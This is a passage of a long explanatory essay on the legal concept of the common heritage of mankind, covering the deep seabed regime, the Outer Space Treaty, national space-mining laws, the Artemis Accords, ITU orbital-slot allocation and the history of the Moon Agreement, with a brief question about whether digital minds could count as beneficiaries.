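# The common heritage of mankind: what the space and seabed treaties show about allocating resources for all humanity, and for digital minds

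## What it means to call a place the common heritage of mankind

The common heritage of mankind is a legal status for places that lie outside every state's territory. No one may own such a place, and states must manage its resources together and share the benefits on behalf of all humankind. Two treaties contain the phrase, one covering the Moon and the other celestial bodies of the solar system, and one covering the deep seabed. States manage the deep seabed's resources through the International Seabed Authority (the Authority) in Kingston, Jamaica. An older treaty, on outer space in general, has the looser wording "the province of all mankind" and provides for no managing body.

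The idea responds to the advantage that international law gives first comers. The law has long let a state acquire land that belongs to no other state by occupying it, which means taking possession of it and administering it. The more remote the land, the less control the law has required. In the nineteenth century the great powers held strips of African coast and claimed rights over a hinterland where they controlled almost nothing. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted the colonisation of part of Greenland as occupation of the whole. By that standard, the first state with the right machines could acquire a great deal of ocean floor with little presence there. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, reviewed these precedents in a speech on 1 November 1967, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967).

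### Pardo's speech and the Declaration of 1970

Malta had been independent for three years. The writer Elisabeth Mann Borgese, who introduced Pardo's collected speeches, *The Common Heritage* (1975), thought the country's small size explained a good deal, because small states gain most from a strong international order and have a better chance of shaping one in a field that the large powers do not yet dominate.

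Pardo's main evidence was the manganese nodule, a roughly potato-shaped lump of metal oxides. Nodules lie loose on the ocean floor at depths of 1,500 to 6,000 metres and contain nickel, copper and cobalt as well as manganese. He took his figures from a 1965 book by John Mero, who estimated that the nodules in the Pacific alone held 14.7 billion tons of nickel. That was enough to last 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 100 years for the known reserves on land. Mero also estimated that a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and recover metal worth $40 to $100.

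Pardo thought the existing law let coastal states claim more of the seabed as their technology improved. The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf gave a coastal state sovereign rights over the adjacent seabed to a depth of 200 metres or, beyond that, as far down as exploitation was possible. Pardo quoted the Japanese jurist Shigeru Oda, who concluded that all the submerged land in the world already counted as continental shelf, which left coastal states to divide it along median lines as they became able to exploit it. On that reading, the governments that held Guam, the Azores or Clipperton would have rights over millions of square miles. Other lawyers thought the word "adjacent" ruled this out. Governments were acting before the question was settled, and the United States had already leased tracts several hundred fathoms down.

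Pardo told the UN General Assembly that it was an illusion to think poor coastal states would benefit from dividing up the ocean floor, even though each would get a piece. He did not believe that a state able to mine a rich deposit would leave it alone merely because a less equipped state had a theoretical claim to it. He expected a scramble bigger than the colonial one in Africa and Asia, along with an arms race on the sea floor. He also expected seabed mining to hold down prices for countries that lived by exporting the same metals from land.

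A member of the US House of Representatives had asked "why the rush?", arguing that existing law was reasonable and that new legal barriers would deter investors before anyone could mine. The congressman was closer to right about the timing. *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction* (Egede and Charles, 2021) concludes that Pardo overestimated how close exploitation was. This mistake doesn't undermine his main argument, that states should agree on a rule before they can exploit the seabed because nobody can get it back once states have appropriated it. But it did matter for the proposed fund for poor countries, because the money had to come from working mines.

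Pardo asked for a declaration that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is a common heritage of mankind, then a set of principles, then a treaty that would fix the limits of the area and create an agency to run it. In the memorandum that brought the item before the United Nations, Malta wanted the net financial benefits from the seabed to go primarily to the development of poor countries. The agency would have wide powers over all activity on the ocean floor, and would hold them "not as a sovereign, but as a trustee for all countries". Pardo did not want the General Assembly itself in that role because, as Egede and Charles relate, he thought the technologically advanced states would never accept oversight by a body in which small states have the same vote as large ones.

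Others had used the phrase before Pardo. In July 1967 a conference of lawyers and judges called the high seas the common heritage of all mankind, and Pardo read their resolution aloud. A year earlier President Lyndon Johnson had said that the ocean bottoms must remain "the legacy of all human beings". The law-review article *Common Heritage as Public Trust* (2024) identifies Pardo's own contribution as the link he made to decolonisation when he claimed that the existing rules on acquiring territory left newly independent states unprotected.

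After three years of committee work, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) on 17 December 1970, with 108 states in favour, none against and 14 abstaining. The declaration, which is still the basis of the idea, declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources to be the common heritage of mankind. No state or person may appropriate any part of this area. All states may use it, but only for peaceful purposes. Exploitation must benefit mankind as a whole, with particular consideration for developing countries, and states are responsible for what their companies do there. The Assembly left the administration of the area to a later, "generally agreed upon" treaty and the international institutions it would set up.

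It also left open where the area began. As Mann Borgese pointed out, most of the known riches lay on the continental shelf, so every mile that coastal states added to their own zones reduced the common heritage. Governments disagreed about the text's legal status as well. Assembly resolutions are normally recommendations, and according to *Common Heritage as Public Trust*, industrial states saw this one as a vague statement of policy, while developing states largely argued that it reflected new law.

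### One nodule under three rules

In debates between 1967 and 1970, delegates at the United Nations compared the new phrase "common heritage of mankind" with two old terms from Roman law, *res nullius* and *res communis*. The three differ in what they imply for a single nodule 5,000 metres down in the Pacific.

A *res nullius* is a thing that no one owns and that the first taker may acquire. If the nodule is *res nullius*, any ship may pick it up, and the ship's owner acquires it and keeps whatever it sells for. If the seabed underneath is also *res nullius*, a state can occupy the whole field. It then owns every nodule there, including those nobody has lifted, and anyone who arrives later must pay the state or leave.

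Suppose instead that the seabed is *res communis*, open to use by all and closed to acquisition by anyone, as the high seas are. No state can claim the field now, and two rival ships may work it side by side. What happens to the nodule itself is less clear. A fishing crew owns the fish it has caught without owning any of the sea, and by that analogy the miner keeps the nodule and all the money. But a nodule is part of the seabed in a way that a fish is not, and one could fairly object that carrying it off is acquisition and no longer use. In that case it stays where it is and nobody earns anything. The bare rule does not settle the matter. In 1970 the Assembly itself noted that the law of the high seas had no substantive rules for exploiting the seabed. (Moon rock raises the same puzzle under the Outer Space Treaty.)

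Because the nodule is common heritage, it belongs in a sense to mankind even before anyone lifts it. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) gives all rights in the mineral resources of the deep seabed to mankind as a whole, and the Authority acts on mankind's behalf. A company may take the nodule only if it has a contract with the Authority and is sponsored by a state that is party to the convention. Once the company has lifted the nodule on those terms, the nodule is legally a "mineral" instead of a "resource", and the company can own and sell it. Part of the proceeds goes to the Authority, which must share the money equitably, with special regard to the needs of developing states.

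### What belongs to the idea, and what is in dispute

Lawyers usually say common heritage has five elements: no appropriation, common management, sharing of benefits, peaceful use, and preservation for later generations. *Common Heritage as Public Trust* finds agreement on only three points: nobody may claim sovereignty over the place, its use must be peaceful, and exploitation should benefit humanity at large, at least minimally. As early as 1969, some delegations complained that the phrase "common heritage of mankind" lacked legal content, and Brazil defended it in the UN General Assembly as the cornerstone of any future regime.

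People can agree on the wording of even these elements while disagreeing about what they require. Egede and Charles note that some lawyers take "peaceful" to exclude every military use, while others would allow whatever the UN Charter allows. On the second reading, the submarine-tracking devices that worried Pardo might well be lawful. "Benefit" is just as open to interpretation. Someone who thinks humanity benefits whenever more nickel reaches the market can accept the principle, and so can someone who thinks it requires payments to the poorest countries.

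States have fought hardest over common management, because it determines whether there must be an international body at all and what that body may charge or refuse. Pardo thought management was the central element, and he meant management of every use of the oceans, not just mining. There is also disagreement about whether mankind owns the heritage or merely looks after it, which matters because an owner may use it up, while a trustee has to pass it on. Pardo's own words support both sides. In 1968 he spoke of property that no one could divide without the consent of all. By 1970 he was avoiding the word "property", because for the Romans it had included a right to misuse, and he named the absence of property as the first characteristic of common heritage.

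Preservation is the least settled of the five. Pardo included future generations among his principles in 1967. The Declaration has clauses on pollution and on conserving the area's natural resources but does not mention future generations. Scholars whom Egede and Charles cite derive a duty to preserve from the word "heritage" and conclude that states should leave at least part of the resources in place. Some people take preservation to mean careful mining, perhaps with revenue put into a fund for those not yet born, while others take it to mean a moratorium on mining.

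The scope of the heritage is also in doubt. UNCLOS limits it to minerals, so the definition covers a nodule but not the genetic material of the organisms living on it. Pardo came to want a single regime for the whole ocean beyond national limits, including living things. According to Mann Borgese, he had started with the seabed because the great powers would have kept anything larger off the agenda.

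States have put these ideas into treaty form three times, and rewrote the last of the three before most industrial states would join it.

| Year | Treaty | Status of the place | Who manages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | Exploration and use are "the province of all mankind"; no national appropriation | No one |
| 1979 | Moon Agreement | The Moon and its natural resources are common heritage | A regime that the parties promise to set up once exploitation is about to become feasible |
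| 1982 | UNCLOS, Part XI | The Area (the seabed and subsoil beyond national jurisdiction) and its resources are common heritage | The Authority |
| 1994 | Agreement on Part XI | Common heritage, as before | The Authority, on terms that meet the objections of industrial states |

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967, nine months before Pardo spoke, and he cited it as proof that states could reserve a place for peaceful purposes. UNCLOS did not enter into force until 1994.

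### Who may decide for mankind

A body that allocates resources for all mankind claims authority over many people who were never consulted. Such a body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make binding rules, and in the sociological sense if the people affected believe that it has that right. It can be legitimate in one sense without the other. Pardo's reason for passing over the General Assembly was sociological. He argued that the states with the ships would refuse to obey a body that gave every state an equal vote, not that equal votes were unfair. The 1970 vote is good evidence that governments accepted a principle, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular body has the right to apply it, and governments are not the only ones affected.

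Three things matter in judging such a body. The first is who has a say in its decisions, and whether that includes those who bear the consequences. The second is whether it follows its own rules, gives reasons, and lets outsiders see and challenge what it does. The third is what it delivers, which for the seabed means minerals, money for those entitled to it, and an ocean floor in tolerable condition. A body can do well on one of these and badly on another. It might follow its procedures scrupulously but be of little use to a poor country because it never pays out, or it might pay generously while still answering to only a handful of states.

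A digital mind is an artificial system, such as an advanced AI or an emulation of a human brain, that could matter morally for its own sake. The founders of the space and seabed regimes meant only human beings when they wrote "mankind". If digital minds came to exist, a body that allocates resources "for mankind" would have to decide whether they are among the beneficiaries.

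## The Outer Space Treaty: a ban on ownership with no body to allocate

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basic law for what states and companies do in space. It dates from the race to the Moon, when neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted the other to claim it on arrival. Nearly 120 states are parties, including every state that has landed a spacecraft on the Moon. Four of its seventeen articles bear on resources.

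### What the four articles forbid and leave open

Article I of *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty* makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and requires states to carry them out for the benefit of all countries, whatever their level of development. It gives every state the freedom to explore and use space without discrimination, with free access to all areas of celestial bodies, and it protects scientific investigation. A state therefore needs nobody's permission to land on the Moon, and it may not close off any part of the surface to others. The article defines neither "benefit" nor "use", so it leaves unclear whether extracting and consuming a resource counts as use. That question was not pressing in 1966, when nobody had yet brought back any lunar soil.

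Article II rules out national appropriation of outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Pardo feared that states would gain title to the seabed by using or occupying it, but under Article II a state could run a lunar base for fifty years without coming to own the ground. Most lawyers think the ban also rules out private claims to land, because private title is worth nothing until a state recognises and enforces it, and a state that did so would be appropriating by other means. A few people argue that the word "national" leaves individuals and companies free to claim land. The article does not mention resources.

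Article VI is a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to let private firms in. Private firms may operate, but each state is internationally responsible for its own nationals' activities, and the "appropriate" state must authorise and continually supervise them. The article sets no standard for the licence and does not identify the appropriate state when a company has its registered office in one country, its investors in another and its launch site in a third. A company therefore has some choice over which government licenses it.

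Article IX is the closest the treaty comes to a rule for states operating near each other. States must pay "due regard" to the corresponding interests of the other parties and avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies. A state that has reason to think its activity could harmfully interfere with another's must consult first, and a state that expects such interference may request consultations. The article provides no tribunal, deadline or ranking of claims, so two governments that want the same crater rim can consult in good faith, fail to agree, and both send landers.

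### Why "province of all mankind" pays nobody

The phrase "province of all mankind" applies to an activity, the exploration and use of space, whereas common heritage is the status of a place and its resources. An activity open to all doesn't need anyone to issue permits, so the treaty sets up no assembly, secretariat or fund.

Article I's requirement to benefit all countries could in principle include a duty to pay, but it lacks the terms that a duty to share proceeds needs. It does not specify who owes money, who is entitled to it, or how to calculate the amount, so a government can plausibly claim to have benefited all countries by publishing its weather data. The requirement is still hard to dismiss as symbolic, because it is in an operative article and uses the word "shall", and it would count against a state that used its head start to shut others out.

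When the US Senate considered the treaty in 1967, its Foreign Relations Committee recorded its understanding that Article I left the country free to determine how it shares the benefits of its space activities. Developing countries pressed for years for something firmer, but the declaration on space cooperation that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996 left states free to decide all aspects of their participation on an equitable and mutually acceptable basis. Lawyers still argue about Article I's paragraph on sharing benefits, and no state has ever received a payment under it. Töpfer (2026), in *For the Benefit of All Peoples*, was still working towards a comprehensive interpretation of the paragraph almost sixty years after it was written.

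### Whether anyone can own what they dig up

The main dispute about Article II is whether its ban covers only territory or the material as well. Those who think it covers only territory argue that the article protects outer space and celestial bodies, which are places. In their view, soil removed from the Moon is no longer part of it, so owning the soil gives nobody any rights over the Moon. Their opponents answer that a celestial body consists entirely of its material, so a ban on owning an asteroid would make little sense if a state could take the asteroid apart and own every piece.

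The two sides also disagree about the word "use". Article I leaves all states free to use outer space, and in ordinary speech using a natural resource includes using it up. But Article II bars states from appropriating outer space by means of use. The two articles are compatible, because a state can have a right to use something without coming to own it through that use. But they do not settle whether Article II forbids ownership of extracted material.

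Most of the weight then falls on the fishing analogy, by which the miner would own the ice as a crew owns its catch. The objection is the same as for the manganese nodule, that ice is part of the ground, and ice does not breed as fish do. Fishing also had a treaty behind it, since the 1958 Convention on the High Seas lists it among the freedoms of the sea, and no space treaty lists a freedom to mine. Opponents add that when states had to choose a rule for the nodule, which resembles lunar ice far more than a herring does, they declined to treat it as a catch. This last point may prove less than they want. States needed a new treaty to take the nodule out of the reach of the first comer, which suggests that the older law had not clearly done so. (The drafters of the Moon Agreement, likewise, barred property in natural resources "in place".)

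State practice gives some support to the view that extracted material can be owned. American astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil between 1969 and 1972, Soviet probes brought back about 300 grams, and both governments treated the material as their property. In 1993 Sotheby's sold three tiny Soviet samples in New York for $442,500, and no government protested. The counterargument is that the samples were taken under the freedom of scientific investigation, in quantities that deprived nobody, so the lack of protest is weak evidence that governments consent to commercial mining.

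Those who read the ban broadly also have an argument that does not depend on what counts as a place. Nobody can give what they do not have, and under Article II a parliament has no authority over lunar ice, so it cannot pass a law granting its citizens title to it. Defenders of such laws reply that the parliament does not grant the ice but only recognises its citizens' ownership of what they have taken, as it does with tuna. This reply is coherent, but it assumes the point in dispute, which is whether taking the ice confers ownership.

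### A tonne of lunar ice

A company that wants one tonne of ice from the Moon could dig for it in a permanently dark crater near the south pole. In 2009 NASA crashed a spent rocket stage into one such crater, Cabeus, and estimated from the debris that water made up about 5.6 per cent of the soil by mass. At that concentration, the company would have to dig up about 18 tonnes of soil.

If Article II covers only territory, nobody owns the ice in the ground, but the company owns whatever it extracts. It may use the ice as drinking water, split it into rocket fuel or sell it, and it owes no one a share. It has no right to the crater, and a rival may dig nearby as long as each shows due regard for the other. This seems reasonable for a single tonne, but suppose the crater holds 10,000 tonnes within reach and the company takes it all. Even though nobody has claimed the crater, no one else will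 ever get water from it, which looks much like appropriation by means of use.

If Article II covers resources as well, the company cannot own the tonne of ice at any stage. On a strict reading, an astronaut could not drink it either, because that would leave none of it for anyone else. A milder reading would let crews consume what they need on the spot but forbid sale, so a company could use the ice as fuel in its own engine but could not sell it to another company for the same purpose. Sales could be allowed with the consent of a body acting for mankind, as on the seabed, but the treaty establishes no such body, so the ice could not be sold.

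The territorial reading of the ban fits the treaty's text and practice better when a company extracts a tonne, but the broader reading makes more sense of the ban when the company extracts the whole deposit. The treaty sets no threshold between the two cases. Under either reading, it also has no rule for deciding which of two companies that arrive in the same month may dig first.

### National laws and the Artemis Accords

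Governments that wanted mining legislated before there was an agreed answer. In November 2015 the United States passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, under which a US citizen who recovers a space resource may possess, own, transport, use and sell it. The right is subject to the country's international obligations, and Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Congress thus assumed the territorial reading of Article II.

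Luxembourg followed in 2017 with a law whose first article allows space resources to be owned. A company needs a ministerial authorisation and a registered office in Luxembourg, but it does not need Luxembourgish owners, since the law was largely meant to attract foreign firms. The United Arab Emirates introduced permits for exploiting and selling space resources in 2019. Under Japan's 2021 act, a company becomes the owner of the material it mines if it follows its approved plan and takes possession of the material intending to own it.

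These laws do not bind other countries. A US statute can stop an American court from denying an American company ownership of the ice it extracts, but it cannot oblige China to recognise that ownership. Pavlova and Klyuchnikova's *International Legal and National Aspects of Regulation of Space Resource Extraction Activities* compares the four countries' laws with Article II and describes Russia's criticism of them. According to the National Space Society's *COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025), some governments at the UN space committee's 2025 session called such laws incompatible with the article, while others defended them as lawful and necessary for innovation.

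The United States has tried to get other countries to accept its reading of the treaty. An executive order of April 2020 stated that the country "does not view [space] as a global commons" and told officials to seek international support for the public and private use of space resources. Later that year NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, at prices from $1 to $15,000. NASA hardly needed the soil, but a sale would set a precedent, and a government with enough unchallenged precedents can later cite them as evidence of what the treaty means. The label "global commons" remains contested. In August 2026 the European Union used it to describe outer space at the UN Conference on Disarmament, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space*. But the EU was speaking about weapons, and several of its members have accepted the American position on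 mining.

The United States and seven other countries launched the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for civil space exploration, in October 2020. The Accords are a legally nonbinding political commitment. In Section 10, the signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. The word "inherently" leaves open the possibility that some extraction, perhaps emptying a whole crater, could amount to appropriation. The Accords also provide for temporary safety zones around operations, where others should give notice and coordinate to avoid interference. Critics worry that a safety zone around the best ice would work like a claim to it.

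Vietnam became the 78th signatory of the Artemis Accords on 28 October 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *US welcomes Vietnam's accession to Artemis Accords on space exploration* (2026), and NASA expects more to follow. A month earlier, when there were 76, Dooren (2026) reported in *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories* that nearly two-thirds of Outer Space Treaty signatories had also signed the Accords.

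So many governments have signed that the broad reading of Article II is harder to present as the common view, but that doesn't make the narrow reading law for everyone. Under the ordinary rules on treaties, a later agreement about what a treaty means is authoritative when it is among the treaty's parties, and about a third of the Outer Space Treaty's parties, including China and Russia, have not joined this one. Some of those that did sign may have cared more about a place in NASA's lunar programme than about Section 10.

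### The UN working group

All sides meet in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which works by consensus. At a UN meeting in April 2026, the Czech delegation called it the "most legitimate forum" for space law. The committee set up a working group on space resources in 2021. The group's mandate, given in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, is to study existing law and draft a set of "initial recommended principles" by 2027, which the General Assembly might then adopt. The mandate includes benefit-sharing only as a possible topic for later work.

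*Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), the July 2025 text by the group's chair and vice-chair, separates the matters on which they saw a common understanding "in general terms" from those on which they did not. The first part mostly restates the treaty, but adds that states should report the location and results of their activities, restore sites to their original condition as far as practicable, and have regard to countries that cannot yet take part but may wish to later. Even this part has many square brackets, which mark wording that someone has not accepted. One bracketed line in the preamble would call space resources "an integral part of outer space", which would support the view that Article II covers them.

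The part of the text without a common understanding includes the clause on extraction, which is worded almost the same as Section 10 of the Artemis Accords, as well as safety zones and a proposed duty not to deplete a deposit. It also lists equitable benefit-sharing and an international licensing mechanism, but only as topics that a future revision could take up. One member state proposed that governments consider a special international body to ensure compliance, an approach closer to the Authority in Kingston. Another wanted the text to be expressly non-binding and to offer investors predictability, which is closer to the Accords.

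Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), a submission from a non-governmental observer, shows that there was still no common understanding on the extraction clause in the October 2025 draft. UNOOSA lists a further draft from December. In April 2026 Freeland told the UN's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, that the working group would go through the text in order, circulate a consolidated version by early September and hold up to six more meetings before the next annual session, in the hope of reaching consensus by 2027. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, dates the first of these meetings to 24 September 2026.

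By late 2026 the group had a schedule and a draft, but no agreement on the question that matters most to miners. Consensus is slow partly because any member can veto a single word. At the committee's session in June 2026, the Secure World Foundation, a space-policy organisation, watched delegations fail to agree on alternatives to one disputed term because China and several others wanted UN documents to keep their explicit references to developing countries. The group may well produce principles in 2027, but they would most likely repeat Article II and leave each side free to interpret it as before.

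### Orbital slots: allocation without ownership

A bracketed phrase in the UN draft would exclude satellite orbits and radio spectrum from its definition of space resources. States already allocate these through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and have done so for decades without anyone owning them.

A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears still from the ground and a fixed dish can point at it. Only one ring, the geostationary orbit, allows this. Satellites that use the same frequencies and serve the same region have to keep a couple of degrees apart to avoid interfering with each other. At two degrees, the ring has room for 180 of them. Some positions are much better than others, because a satellite over the Pacific is of no use to a broadcaster in Europe.

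The ITU assigns positions and frequencies for most services on a first-come basis. A company cannot apply itself, so its government files for a position and a set of frequencies. Governments that file later must coordinate with those already in the queue and show that they will not cause harmful interference. After coordination, the ITU enters the assignment in its master register, which entitles the satellite to protection from interference by later ones. The government must bring the assignment into use within seven years of filing or lose it. The assignment gives the government a right to transmit from the position without interference, but not ownership of the position.

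The rule rewards whoever is ready first, which in the 1970s meant a few rich countries, but it also rewards filing early without being ready to use a position. Around 1990 Tonga filed for 16 orbital positions that it had no satellites to fill. It kept fewer than half after established operators objected, and set about leasing them to foreign companies.

In December 1976 a group of equatorial countries, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, declared in Bogotá that the segments of the geostationary orbit above their land were national territory, and that placing a satellite there required their permission. Since Article II bars such claims in outer space, they had to argue that the orbit was not in outer space. They noted that no treaty says where outer space begins, and argued that the orbit belongs with the Earth because it exists only through the Earth's gravity. The physics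 does not support them, because the pull that keeps a satellite in place comes from the whole planet, not just the country beneath it. Their reasoning would also mean that the Moon's orbit is not in outer space. The declaration treated the segments above the high seas as the common heritage of mankind, so the signatories would have had a share in those as well as sovereignty over their own.

No other state accepted the claim, and satellite operators ignored it. The signatories gradually stopped claiming sovereignty and asked for preferential rights instead, although Colombia's 1991 constitution still lists its segment of the orbit as part of the country. The signatories' complaint about the queue was more successful. The ITU's basic treaty now describes orbits and frequencies as limited natural resources to which countries should have equitable access, taking into account the needs of developing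 countries and "the geographical situation of particular countries".

The more substantial answer was to reserve positions for each country. In 1977 an ITU conference gave every country in Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania its own positions and channels for satellite broadcasting, and the Americas followed in 1983. A further plan, completed in 1988, guarantees every member state at least one position with 800 megahertz of bandwidth for ordinary satellite communications. A country keeps this allotment even if it doesn't use it. Outside the planned frequency bands, positions are still assigned first come, first served, so the system as a whole is a compromise between early users and later ones.

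The reservations have been less useful than they sound. A country that cannot afford a satellite can do little with a place for one, and many allotments have gone unused for decades. Some also deteriorated technically as other countries added satellites around them, so in 2019 the ITU opened a priority window for the affected governments to file for better ones. The ITU charges fees to cover its processing costs but collects no rent, so a poor country gets a chance to take part but no income from those who already do.

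Even so, the ITU has kept the United States, Russia and China inside one system of allocation for half a century, and no body for space minerals has come close to that. Much of the reason is physical. An operator who ignores the register is likely to jam its own signal along with its neighbour's, so following the rules is in its interest even though the ITU has no power to punish anyone. A company that takes ice without permission does itself no such harm. A mistaken or unfair allocation of an orbital position can also be corrected, because the position can be reused once the satellite leaves it, while ice that has been taken and used cannot be reallocated.

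The ITU's work now extends to the Moon. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *ITU adopts first-ever resolution on spectrum use for lunar exploration* (2026) that ten countries had submitted frequency filings for projects on or around the Moon by November 2026, when the union's highest conference adopted a resolution on lunar radio from China, Russia and Brazil. A company that mines ice near the lunar south pole will therefore need its government to file for the frequencies its machines use to communicate, but no equivalent body accepts filings for the ice.

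## The Moon Agreement: a promised regime that few states joined

Twelve years after the Outer Space Treaty, governments completed the Moon Agreement, which promised the rules for lunar mining that the earlier treaty lacked. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 5 December 1979. It entered into force on 11 July 1984, thirty days after Austria became the fifth state to ratify it, and it is still in force. But it binds only the states that join, and no leading space power has joined. The United States, Russia, China and Japan never signed it. France, Guatemala, India and Romania signed between 1980 and 1982 but have not ratified it.

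The depositary's register, the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, lists seventeen parties: Chile, the Philippines and Uruguay (1981), the Netherlands (1983), Austria (1984), Australia and Pakistan (1986), Mexico (1991), Morocco (1993), Kazakhstan (2001), Belgium (2004), Peru (2005), Lebanon (2006), Türkiye (2012), Kuwait (2014), Venezuela (2016) and Armenia (2018). Saudi Arabia joined in 2012, gave notice of withdrawal on 5 January 2023 and ceased to be a party on 5 January 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* also has an entry for Colombia, but this looks like a filing error. The same database records elsewhere that the instrument Colombia deposited on 21 March 2024 ratified the Outer Space Treaty.

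The other UN space treaties have far more parties than the Moon Agreement. COPUOS's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) lists 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty, 100 each to the treaties on rescuing astronauts and on liability for damage, and 76 to the treaty on registering spacecraft.

### What Article 11 promises

The Agreement's rules on resources are mostly in the eight paragraphs of Article 11. Paragraph 1 makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, which "finds its expression" in the Agreement's provisions, particularly paragraph 5. "Moon" here also covers asteroids and every other celestial body in the solar system except the Earth. Paragraph 2 repeats the ban on national appropriation.

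For states that joined the Moon Agreement, paragraph 3 settles the argument over the word "national" in the Outer Space Treaty's ban. No state, organisation, company or individual can own the Moon's surface, subsurface or natural resources "in place", and building a base creates no title to the ground under it. The words "in place" suggest that a miner can own ice once it has been extracted, which is how American negotiators understood them. The summary in *Moon Agreement*, from the disarmament organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative, omits "in place" and so describes a ban on owning lunar resources even after extraction.

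Paragraph 4 gives all parties an equal right to explore and use the Moon. Paragraph 5 commits them to establishing an international regime to govern exploitation "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". It doesn't describe the body that would run the regime or name anyone to decide when exploitation is close to feasible. To prepare for the regime, paragraph 6 requires parties to tell the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about any natural resources they discover, as far as is practicable.

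Under paragraph 7, the regime's main purposes are to develop the resources in an orderly and safe way, manage them rationally, expand opportunities to use them, and share the benefits equitably among all the parties. The sharing must give special consideration to developing countries and to countries that have contributed directly or indirectly to exploring the Moon. The paragraph does not rank these two groups, so a regime could arguably comply whether it gave nine-tenths of the benefits to the countries that built the rockets or to the poorest countries. The clause also covers only states that have joined the Agreement, so a poor country outside it would have no claim under the clause.

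Paragraph 8 requires all activities involving lunar resources to be compatible with those purposes and with Article 6(2), which lets parties collect samples and, during scientific work, use appropriate quantities of lunar material to support their missions. A research crew may therefore use the ice it finds for drinking water or fuel, a question the Outer Space Treaty does not settle. It is less clear whether a company may sell ice before the regime exists.

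Article 18 required the General Assembly to put the question of revising the Agreement on its provisional agenda ten years after entry into force. The Assembly took up the question in its 1994 session, in a resolution on space cooperation listed in the European Space Agency's *Moon Agreement*, but no revision followed. The parties can also call a review conference if a third of them (currently six states) ask for one and a majority (nine) agree. The conference must consider how to carry out Article 11, paragraph 5, in light of technological developments.

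No such conference has ever met, though there is now more reason to hold one. IBTimes Australia's *Who Owns the Moon?* describes NASA's plan to build a base at the lunar south pole by 2032 for roughly $20 billion. A government could reasonably argue that exploitation is getting close, even though a base isn't a mine. It would be asking nine countries to open talks on rules for the countries that have landed spacecraft on the Moon, which none of the nine has done.

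### A text that the superpowers accepted and did not join

Argentina proposed making lunar resources common heritage in a draft it submitted in July 1970. The jurist Aldo Armando Cocca wrote the draft, and NASA's notice of Buono's history *Governing the Moon* (2024) describes him as the treaty's most important single author. Apollo 11 had landed a year earlier, and developing countries feared that a few advanced states would keep the Moon's resources for themselves. They wanted a treaty to secure them a share before anyone could mine. India and Iran also included the common heritage in their own drafts on natural resources.

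The Soviet Union wanted a narrower treaty. Its 1971 draft left out common heritage. In 1973, as Fukushima and Akiyama (2026) relate in *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition?*, it argued that "heritage" was not a term in Soviet civil law and so could have only a philosophical meaning. It also wanted the treaty to cover the Moon alone, while the United States wanted it to cover Mars, Venus and the other celestial bodies. The Soviet Union also opposed a 1972 American proposal that states give sixty days' notice of every mission. Under the final text, states report on a mission only after launch.

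A Brazilian compromise ended Soviet resistance to the common heritage by having the phrase take its meaning only from the Agreement itself and not from other treaties. Paragraph 1 therefore refers to the Agreement's own provisions. The United States had sided with the developing countries in this argument, which fits poorly with the later American claim that Moscow and the Third World had designed the treaty against free enterprise.

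A memorandum of September 1971 from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, is limited evidence that neither superpower took the negotiations seriously. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*, a commentary by the space lawyers Stefan-Michael Wedenig and Jack Wright Nelson, quotes the memorandum. It records a consensus that the Soviet draft was "largely a time consumer", meant to keep the UN space committee busy, and that the United States would support it. Wedenig and Nelson wonder whether this was negotiation in good faith. But the memorandum predates most of the bargaining and concerns a draft without the contentious clause, and a government that only wanted to waste time would probably not have proposed the notice rule the following year.

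Fukushima and Akiyama attribute the Agreement's adoption to the committee's growth and its consensus rule. The committee grew from 24 members in 1959 to about 50, many of them newly independent, and the rule made each member settle for wording that the others could accept. This helps explain why the text is so vague. Under the same rule, the United States and the Soviet Union could have blocked the treaty, but they let it through. They risked little by doing so, because a state that joins a consensus on a text has no duty to ratify it.

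### How the United States let it drop

In late 1979 the Carter administration supported the Agreement and seemed likely to sign. The L5 Society opposed it most energetically. Its members hoped to live in the huge orbiting settlements that the physicist Gerard O'Neill wanted to build from lunar material. Keith and Carolyn Henson had founded the society in Tucson in 1975, with the stated aim of disbanding it at a mass meeting in a space colony. By 1978 it had only about 3,000 members, according to Michaud (1986) in *Reaching for the High Frontier*.

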